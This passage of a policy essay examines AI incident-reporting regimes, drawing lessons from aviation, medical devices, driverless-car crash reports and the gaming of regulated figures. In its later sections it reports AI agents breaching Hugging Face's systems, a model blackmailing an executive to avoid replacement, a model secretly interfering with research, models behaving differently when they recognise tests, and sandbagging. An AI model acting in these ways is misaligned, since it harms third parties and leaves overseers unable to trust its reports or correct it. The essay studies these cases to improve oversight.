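After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate its agents' behaviour. Mission Local reports that they could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregularities in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Other companies could learn a lot from the investigation about how agents behave, but little about why warnings inside OpenAI didn't reach the right people.

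GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, makes seven recommendations:

1. Require companies to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to identify whose agents did something. Hugging Face announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI told it whose agents were responsible.
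5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation may matter most, since most of these incidents happened before a release. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (March 2025) called for a mandatory system, but only for deployed models, so it would probably have left out a breach by an unreleased model.

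OpenAI now supports part of this and wants SB 53 to require monitoring for potential serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Monitoring would help detect incidents, but a duty to monitor is weaker than a duty to report what the monitoring finds. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* goes further than either duty, proposing an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, along with voluntary reporting and a reporting channel for the public.

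### Objections to wider duties

Wider duties would cost companies time when their staff are busiest. The EU's code reduces the burden by letting a company leave gaps in its first report and cover similar incidents together. A more serious problem is that "could have caused harm" describes an enormous number of events. Suppose that an agent tries to cross some boundary in 1% of test runs. A review of 140,000 runs would produce:

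140,000 × 0.01 = 1,400 reports

If regulators required a report of every near miss, most reports would be trivial, and officials might overlook the important ones. A better rule would require prompt reports only of near misses that could plausibly have led to serious harm, and periodic counts of the rest.

Legal exposure is harder to deal with. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew could be as useful to a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the breach "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major lab has found. The suit may well be justified, but lawyers at other companies will have noticed that a long list of known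 incidents can end up in a complaint.

The EU's code says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in it. In California, incident reports are exempt from public-records law, but the attorney general, who enforces SB 53, can share them with other parts of government.

### What aviation does

American aviation found a way to get reports from people who feared punishment. In December 1974, an airliner crashed into a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no good system for warning pilots at other airlines.

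The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but many pilots didn't trust the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the programme in 1976. Its staff remove names and other identifying details from the reports, look for hazards and send out warnings.

The FAA doesn't use the reports for enforcement, except when they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation another way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years.

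A reporting system for AI could work like the one for pilots, with a technical body such as NIST receiving reports of near misses and a separate agency enforcing the law. Two differences would make this harder. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so removing a company's name from a report might not hide its identity. A company also has more to gain from carelessness than a pilot does, so immunity for companies that report should probably not cover actual harm, repeated failures or anything reported late.

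### Medical devices and missing data

Making reports mandatory doesn't guarantee useful ones. American manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration, usually within 30 days. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that 108 were potentially related to the AI, while 148 didn't contain enough information to tell. The true share could therefore be anywhere between:

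108 / 429 ≈ 25%

(108 + 148) / 429 ≈ 60%

Definitions also affect counts of near misses. *More than algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023) classified 266 safety events involving devices that use machine learning. Only 4% were near misses in which someone stepped in to prevent harm, but another 66% were hazards that could have caused harm. The share of near misses is therefore 4%, or 70% if hazards count.

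Under-reporting is harder to demonstrate, because nobody has a list of the missing reports. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) looked at about 950 AI devices and found that a handful accounted for nearly all the reports. This seems more likely to be because many problems went unnoticed, or nobody connected them to the AI, than because the other devices were very safe. Babic and colleagues concluded that the reporting system was not good enough for assessing the devices' safety.

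### When a rising count is good news

Better reporting can raise a count even as incidents become rarer, just as better monitoring can with attempts to subvert research. Suppose that a country introduces a safe harbour, and companies become much more willing to report minor incidents:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Minor incidents | 500 | 400 |
| Share reported | 4% | 25% |
| Minor incidents reported | 20 | 100 |
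| Serious incidents | 10 | 8 |
| Serious incidents reported | 9 | 7 |
| **All incidents** | **510** | **408** |
| **All reports** | **29** | **107** |

Incidents have fallen by a fifth, but reports have nearly quadrupled. The number of serious incidents is a better guide than the number of reports if companies report nearly all serious incidents, though a fall from nine to seven could easily be chance.

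Regulators can also estimate how much they are missing by comparing two lists. Suppose that a company reports 30 incidents in a year, outside researchers find 20, and five are on both lists. The company reported a quarter of the incidents that outsiders found. If it reported a quarter of all incidents, the total is:

30 × 20 / 5 = 120

This estimate assumes that the company is no more likely to report an incident because outsiders could also find it. But some incidents are easy for everyone to spot, and companies may hurry to report whatever they expect to become public. Both would make the overlap larger and the estimate too low, so the real total would probably be more than 120.

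## Crash reporting for driverless cars

American regulators have collected reports of crashes involving driverless cars for years, so these cars have one of the longest records of mandatory outcome reporting for any AI system. Crashes are also easier to count than most AI incidents, because they cause physical damage and another driver, a police officer or an insurer usually knows about them. Even so, regulators have long argued about what to count and what to divide the count by, and in 2023 one company omitted the worst part of a crash from its report.

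### The Standing General Order

In 2021, NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, issued a Standing General Order that requires named companies to report crashes. The order applies to companies that make or operate vehicles with automated driving systems or driver-assistance systems, and it named 106 of them in May 2026. A company must report a crash if either kind of system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls the speed while a human driver watches the road.

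Without the 30-second rule, a company could say that its driving system was off when the car crashed. In October 2021, for example, a test car run by Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a California State Assembly background paper for a hearing, explains that tiny rounding errors had made the driving system shut itself down within 2.5 seconds of the crash.

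NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, sets these deadlines:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar person struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
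| Less damage, but the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

The time limit for reporting starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't confirmed the facts. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day. NHTSA publishes most of each report, but companies can ask it to withhold the three details that are probably most useful for working out why the car crashed: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened.

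The amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 eased the rules. NHTSA dropped a one-day deadline for certain crashes, added the $1,000 threshold, and stopped asking companies for monthly reports when they had nothing to report. Two companies no longer both have to report the same crash unless they have different information about it. Companies also no longer have to report driver-assistance crashes that only lead to a tow. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised this last change.

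The agency estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319. It argues that minor collisions rarely help it find defects, which sounds right. But fewer reports after the June 2025 amendment don't show that the cars got safer. Anyone comparing 2024 with 2026 should use a category the amendment didn't change, such as crashes in which an air bag deployed.

In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the amended order unchanged, and it plans to make the order a permanent regulation. It turned down requests to collect data on near misses and to have outsiders verify the reports. Verification would delay the reports, which NHTSA wants while the evidence is fresh, and the agency already checks them against police reports, news stories and consumer complaints.

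### Crashes without miles

Under the order, NHTSA does not collect the number of miles driven. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism that isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. NHTSA can ask for mileage if it opens an investigation. This is a decent argument if the aim is to find defects, because one strange crash can reveal a bug, such as Pony.ai's rounding errors, however far the fleet has driven.

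People still use crash counts to compare companies. Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes* cites a Reuters finding that Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes that companies had reported by late 2024. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that Tesla had more cars with driver assistance on the road than other companies and collected more real-time crash data. Without knowing how many miles were driven using each company's system, nobody can tell from the 40 crashes whether Tesla's is worse than its rivals'.

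Borrowing a denominator from somewhere else can be worse than having none. According to the California State Assembly, companies reported 927 crashes of autonomous vehicles to NHTSA in the 12 months before the hearing in June 2026. Companies with California testing permits drove about 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. Dividing one by the other gives:

927 / 9 million = 103 crashes per million miles

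That figure is meaningless because it compares crashes from all over the country, including those of commercial robotaxis, with miles from tests in California alone. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

NHTSA also says that collecting mileage would add to companies' paperwork. That seems a weak reason not to collect it from robotaxi operators, who know how far their cars have driven. California now makes them report it every month.

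### California's disengagement reports

California first tried a different measure, disengagements, which happen when the technology fails or when safety requires the test driver to take over. From 2014, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing autonomous cars to report their miles and disengagements. For 2019, Waymo reported one disengagement per 13,219 miles and Cruise one per 12,221, according to Claims Journal (2020).

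Companies had a lot of leeway in deciding which takeovers to report, as Insurance Journal's *Why Safety Numbers on Driverless Cars Don’t Add Up* (2018) warned, yet the press often used those figures to rank companies. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, complained that some takeovers were only a courtesy to other drivers. In Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, he also said that the measure was pushing companies to test in easier places.

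The measure could also reward dangerous testing. Suppose two companies each test the same model of car for 100,000 miles. The first tells its test drivers to take over whenever they have any doubt, and they do so 50 times. The second tells its drivers to wait and see whether the car can handle the situation. They take over ten times, and one of the cars hits a cyclist. The second company can report 10,000 miles per disengagement and the first 2,000, so the second looks five times better despite the crash.

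The reports also didn't cover cars in commercial service, which were most of the autonomous cars the public was riding in. The DMV said in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that it hadn't designed the reports for comparing companies.

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that abolished disengagement reports. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) accepts the industry's argument that many takeovers are routine and have little to do with safety. Companies had 120 days to prepare for the new reports, which cover:

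- System failures, when a test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably.
- Immobilisations, when a car with no driver stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely.
- Hard braking during tests, when a car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.
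- Miles driven.
- Crashes, in NHTSA's format, even if NHTSA abolishes its own order.

The first of these still relies on the company to judge whether a malfunction prompted the takeover. Hard braking has a physical definition that a car's computer can apply automatically, but it can be a sign of good or bad driving. The car may be avoiding a child, or it may be braking for no reason and risking a hit from behind. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported to California from 2018 to 2022. The DMV narrowed the definition to exclude harmless braking, but the 35 mph limit also excludes slower city streets.

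Reports of immobilisations are a useful addition to crash reports because a stopped car can be dangerous without crashing, and a regulator that counted only crashes could miss the danger. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the road when the traffic lights went out. The DMV had been learning about such events from social media and the news. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA warned developers that driverless cars had repeatedly driven into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters.

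### How many miles would be enough?

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation is the 3/*n* bound for a test with no failures, with miles in place of trials:

*n* ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10<sup>-8</sup>) ≈ 275 million miles

If a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the fleet would have to drive about 435 million miles to give us the same confidence.

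Even a much safer fleet would probably fail this test. Suppose the cars really cause half as many deaths per mile as people do. Over 275 million miles, they would cause 1.5 deaths on average, and the chance of none at all is:

*e*<sup>-1.5</sup> ≈ 22%

A regulator that required 275 million miles without a death would reject a fleet twice as safe as human drivers almost four times out of five. The test also counts every mile equally. Miles driven in sunny Phoenix show little about how the cars handle snow, and miles driven before a major software update may show little about the new version.

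Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove that driverless cars were safe by test-driving them before release. Studying injuries is much quicker than studying deaths because injuries are about 70 times as common.

### Waymo compared with human drivers

By 2025, Waymo had driven far enough to compare its crash rates with those of human drivers. Kusano and colleagues (2025), a team of Waymo researchers, did this in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They covered driving with nobody behind the wheel up to January 2025, taking the crashes from the reports to NHTSA and the miles from Waymo's website. The human crash rates were for similar roads in the same areas.

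Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with air bag deployments, and with suspected serious injuries or worse than the human benchmark. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those with injuries were 96% rarer (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those with air bag deployments were 91% rarer (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists were also significantly rarer. The researchers found no significant increase in any of the 11 crash types they studied, although they had too little data on the rarest types to detect a small one.

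One concern is that Waymo employees did the study using mileage that Waymo supplied. NHTSA can penalise the company for leaving out a crash, but the agency's order doesn't require a mileage figure that could be checked. Still, if there were no real reduction, Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage 25-fold to show a 96% reduction, which is hard to believe.

Critics have a stronger case against the choice of benchmark. The data on human crashes come mostly from police reports, which leave out many minor collisions, whereas a robotaxi company has to report nearly all of its crashes. Suppose human drivers have two police-reported injury crashes per million miles and Waymo reports one, which makes Waymo's rate 50% lower. If the police miss a third of human injury crashes, the true human rate is three, and Waymo's is 67% lower. Researchers can correct for the missing crashes, but they have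 to estimate how many there are.

The average driver is also a fairly lenient standard, since the average includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars without automatic braking. It is the right comparison if robotaxis replace a typical mix of driving. If they mainly replace sober professional drivers in new cars, the improvement would be smaller.

The study covers too few miles to compare death rates. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, and would more likely than not cause none. A good average can also hide poor driving in particular situations. Stillman, in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, reports that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, and that its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. NHTSA is now developing standards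 and tests for specific driving skills.

I think there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in the places where the cars operate. We can infer much less from it about how safely the cars would drive in conditions that are new to them.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet.

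Cruise's early reports to NHTSA described the collision but not the dragging. Cruise also showed the DMV a video of the crash. The DMV said that the footage ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned what happened next from another government agency. Cruise disputed this. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. Cruise recalled 950 cars to fix the software that had made the car move. In 2024, it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine.

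The omission would not have changed any crash statistics, because Cruise had accurately reported one crash with one injured pedestrian. It left out that the car then drove off with the pedestrian underneath it, which was the defect regulators most needed to know about. An official who received only counts would have had no reason to look further. The dragging belonged in the written account, which is one of the three things companies can ask NHTSA to withhold from the public. The case is a good argument for audits and for giving regulators the raw recordings.

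Before the crash, the DMV had also lacked any formal option milder than suspending or revoking a permit. In August 2023, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine, it instead negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet. Under the 2026 rules, it can limit a company's fleet size, location, speed or operation in bad weather. Cruise never got its driverless permits back, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis at the end of 2024.

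### Lessons for general-purpose AI

Rules on AI incidents could copy the way NHTSA defines a crash, which relies on observable events such as an air bag going off. Under California's SB 53, the test is whether a model's deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, which a company and an official can argue about for months. A rule like NHTSA's might require a report whenever an AI agent runs commands on a computer outside its authorised environment, whether or not it does any harm. The Hugging Face breach would have qualified on the first day. An equivalent of the 30-second rule would also stop companies from excluding an incident because the agent had stopped running just before the damage appeared.

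The human benchmark is much harder to copy. Police have recorded car crashes for decades, but nobody knows how many times human programmers break into another company's systems per million hours of work. AI agents also have no close equivalent to miles driven, since an agent can do far less harm in an hour of editing spreadsheets than in an hour of testing a network's defences.

General-purpose models have the advantage of building up exposure quickly. Waymo needed years to drive 56.7 million miles, while a popular model can handle that many requests in a day. But their failures can be harder to notice than a car hitting a pedestrian. A company may not know for months that an agent has been inside its network, and a million requests without a reported incident are weak evidence of safety if nobody was checking for incidents.

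NHTSA can do without reports of near misses because it receives thousands of reports of actual crashes a year and can learn from those. Regulators of frontier models can't wait for a comparable number of catastrophes, so they need the near-miss reports that NHTSA decided not to collect.

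## How reported figures are gamed and checked

Cruise misled regulators by leaving the worst part of a crash out of its report. A company can also mislead regulators with accurate figures through gaming, which means improving a figure without improving what it is meant to represent. Two social scientists described the general problem in the 1970s.

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed, in writing about monetary policy, that a statistic which reliably tracks something tends to stop tracking it once people try to control the statistic. This is Goodhart's law. Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, puts more weight on motives. It holds that the more a figure counts in decisions, the more people will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it is supposed to monitor. Goodhart's law can apply even when everyone is honest. BP's managers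 in Texas City really did reduce injuries, but the injury rate did not measure the risk of an explosion.

Neither law predicts the size of the distortion. Researchers have measured distortions ranging from under 2% to a factor of 40.

### Designing to the test

American regulators tested car emissions in a laboratory. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that apparently detected the test and kept emissions low during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the pollution people had assumed based on the legal limit, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Regulators found out only because a small nonprofit paid a university researcher to test two of the company's cars on the road.

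In the 1990s, makers of heavy diesel truck engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The engines passed, but after some time on the road, their computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mixture in a way that made the engines more responsive and increased emissions. The manufacturers denied that this was cheating and settled out of court.

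Regulators had standardised the laboratory test so that they could compare cars fairly, but this also made the test easy to detect. AI regulators face the same trade-off, because a common set of tests makes developers' figures comparable but also gives developers a fixed target. It seems best to keep the standard test for comparisons and occasionally check the results with a different test, as the nonprofit did.

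### Choosing the moment

The US Environmental Protection Agency measures fine particles in the air at more than 1,200 sites. Between 2001 and 2013, about 42% of the monitors ran only one day in six, on dates the agency published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite images to check the air on the other five days.

Near sites that measured one day in six, the satellite detected 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored days. Pollution didn't differ significantly among the five unmonitored days. The gap disappeared when a monitor was retired, and there was no gap around sites that measured every day. This pattern is hard to explain innocently, because nothing else in a city is likely to follow a six-day cycle.

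A difference of 1.6% is small, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends, but it is an average over counties with very different incentives. The gap was over 7% in counties where recent pollution had been close to the legal limit and almost zero where the air had recently been good, so the figures were least reliable where a decision depended on them.

The penalties for breaking the limit fall on whole counties, and local governments seem to have helped keep the readings low. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less on days when the monitors were running.

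Switching a monitor off on high-pollution days can also keep bad readings out of the record. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou studied a Jersey City monitor that people suspected was deliberately shut down during a huge traffic jam in 2013. The monitor took 33% fewer samples on days when officials had forecast high pollution. A test of more than 1,300 monitors found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. All the readings that were taken could have been correct. An AI developer could likewise leave out bad results by discarding test runs that "failed for technical reasons", so a regulator should ask how many runs the developer excluded and why.

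### Shifting effort and relabelling

From 2001, the government rated each National Health Service hospital and ambulance trust in England yearly, from zero to three stars. The ratings depended heavily on a few targets, and managers of trusts with no stars could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines the effects of this system.

Some of the gains were real. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. The longest waits for planned operations also fell. Despite the gaming, these improvements are evidence that targets can work.

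Some hospitals also gamed the four-hour target by leaving patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them in time, because the four hours began only when patients came through the door. Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 people were thought to have lost their sight over two years as a result.

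Ambulance crews had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and each trust decided which calls were life-threatening. The share that trusts put in this category ranged from under 10% of emergency calls to over 50%. Suppose that a trust has 100 such calls and reaches 60 of them in time:

60 / 100 = 60%

If it moves 20 of the calls it was late for into a less urgent category, it gets:

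60 / (100 − 20) = 75%

The trust now meets the target, although its ambulances arrive no sooner. Some trusts also recorded a suspicious number of responses just under eight minutes.

Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was gaming, because nobody had audited the figures systematically. They thought the government should keep its targets but audit properly and make its measurements less predictable, which seems right to me. AI developers that classify their own incidents face the same temptation to game the figures, and California's definition of a critical safety incident leaves them plenty of room to do so.

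### Choosing what to report

AI developers choose which tests to run, which versions of a model to test and which results to publish. The clearest measured case comes from Chatbot Arena, a popularity ranking rather than a safety test, where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions there before releasing its Llama 4 models. Companies did not have to publish the scores of the versions they dropped.

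Reporting only the best of many scores overstates performance, even if every test is honest. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and luck varies each score with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best score will be about 10 points too high on average. A developer could similarly understate a model's rate of deception by testing many slightly different versions and publishing the lowest rate.

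The remedy for selective reporting is to make developers say in advance which tests they will run and then report every result, as medical journals expect of drug trials. Developers would object that they run thousands of tests during training, most of which mean little. A regulator could limit the rule to tests that a safety framework relies on.

A developer can also skip a test. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, graded nine companies in July and gave none of them more than a C+ for risk assessment. Its reviewers complained of "gaping holes" in xAI's tests of dangerous capabilities, which had no data on AI research. The index relied on public material and a survey that only five of the nine companies answered, so companies may have run some of the apparently missing tests and kept them private. A regulator that sees only what a company chooses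 to publish also can't tell whether a test was skipped or kept private.

### When the model has seen the test

An engineer has to program a car to recognize an emissions test, but an AI model can learn what its tests look like without anyone intending it, because tests and discussions of them end up on the internet and then in its training data.

Suppose that a model would get half the questions right on a test of 200, but has memorised the answers to 40 of them:

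(40 + 0.5 × 160) / 200 = 60%

The score is ten points too high. This error makes the model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, which is at least cautious, but safer than it is on a test of good behaviour.

In a 2025 experiment, researchers put models in charge of email at fictional companies that planned to replace the models. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that in one set-up Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that several later models had scored zero on the original test, but warned that the models' prior knowledge of the test could have affected this result. Because the test is well known, it is hard to tell how much of the fall from 96% to 0% reflects real progress. The same fall would be very strong evidence of progress on a test the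 models had never encountered.

New scenarios are more informative. In a follow-up study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with a simulated research project without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and concealed the interference in 11. The researchers cautioned that they had picked scenarios likely to reveal failures, and that 20 runs per model are too few to rank the models.

### Models that recognise a test

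A model may also recognise a test it has never seen because the situation looks artificial, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of tests and real conversations and asked which was which. Given one of each at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Models have improved a lot since then and are probably better at it now.

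Recognising a test is a problem only if the model then behaves differently. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models had recognised a test and changed their behaviour in some scenarios. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

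The effect on a reported figure can be large. Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use:

reported rate = real rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never in tests it recognises, and it recognises 80% of tests, the developer will report a rate of 0.4%. If it recognises 95%, the developer will report 0.1%. A regulator who knows only the 0.1% figure can't tell whether the real rate is 0.1% or 2%.

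A record with no failures is also weaker evidence if the model recognised that it was being tested. If a model has no failures in 300 trials but recognised 240 of them as tests, only the other 60 are evidence about real use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1% to 5%.

A model could also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Kumari, Anthropic thinks that a model might do this to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring, or because a person told it to. Memorised answers make a capability score too high and sandbagging makes it too low, so a regulator can't assume that errors always overstate the danger.

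Developers can estimate how often a model recognises tests by looking for signs in its written reasoning, but a model can notice a test without writing that down. Anthropic says its methods for measuring test awareness are imperfect. Until they improve, developers should report any misbehaviour rate alongside their best estimate of the share of tests the model recognised. A misbehaviour rate of 0.1% is much better news if the model recognised 5% of the tests than if it recognised 90%.

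### An experiment with auditors

Having a competent outsider check the figures would reduce most of these problems, but outsiders have incentives too. The best evidence on how to handle those incentives comes from polluting factories in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, certain factories there have had to submit a yearly pollution audit. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year. Everyone involved agreed that the audits were unreliable, although the safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

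Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, persuaded the regulator to try something else. They took 473 factories and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
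- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

To check the ordinary audits, the researchers also sent the colleges to some factories under the old rules. There, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, many of them just below it. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, which brings the figure down to about 6%.

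Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once. They reported more truthfully at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

Better figures reduced pollution because the regulator was prepared to act on them. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories. This makes sense because Gujarat's regulator saves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for those far above the limit.

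The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, since the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because repeat visits would do little if factories could still choose lenient auditors, and so would paying auditors more if nobody checked their work.

Random assignment can also fail if the monitor and the party it monitors do other business with each other. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* studied Chinese cities whose air-monitoring stations were run by firms the cities had not chosen. Air pollution appeared to drop around the time a city signed other contracts with the firm assigned to it. A ban on side contracts is therefore worth adding to the Gujarat rules.

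### Who pays, who chooses and who gets in

Much AI safety testing still happens inside the companies that build the models, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* observed in November 2026. But outside evaluation has grown quickly. Companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was getting access similar to an employee's.

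| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the evaluator** | The factory | Researchers, at random | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| **Who pays** | The factory | A central pool | METR's donors and public bodies | Anthropic |
| **Who controls the findings** | The auditor, who files them with the regulator | The auditor, who files them with the regulator | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Accenture has more limited rights to publish |

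METR's funding is closer to the new rules in Gujarat than to the old ones. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no money from AI companies and is funded by donations and support from public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, looks more like the old rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic pays the firm while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Evaluation needs this money, but Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has reasons beyond the fee to stay on good terms with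 a leading developer. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture may be large enough to meet that criterion, but a smaller firm with the same contract probably wouldn't.

The terms of access for outside evaluators have improved. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says that six METR staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and if it removes something, METR can object publicly without revealing what was removed. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, has narrower access and needs approval to publish.

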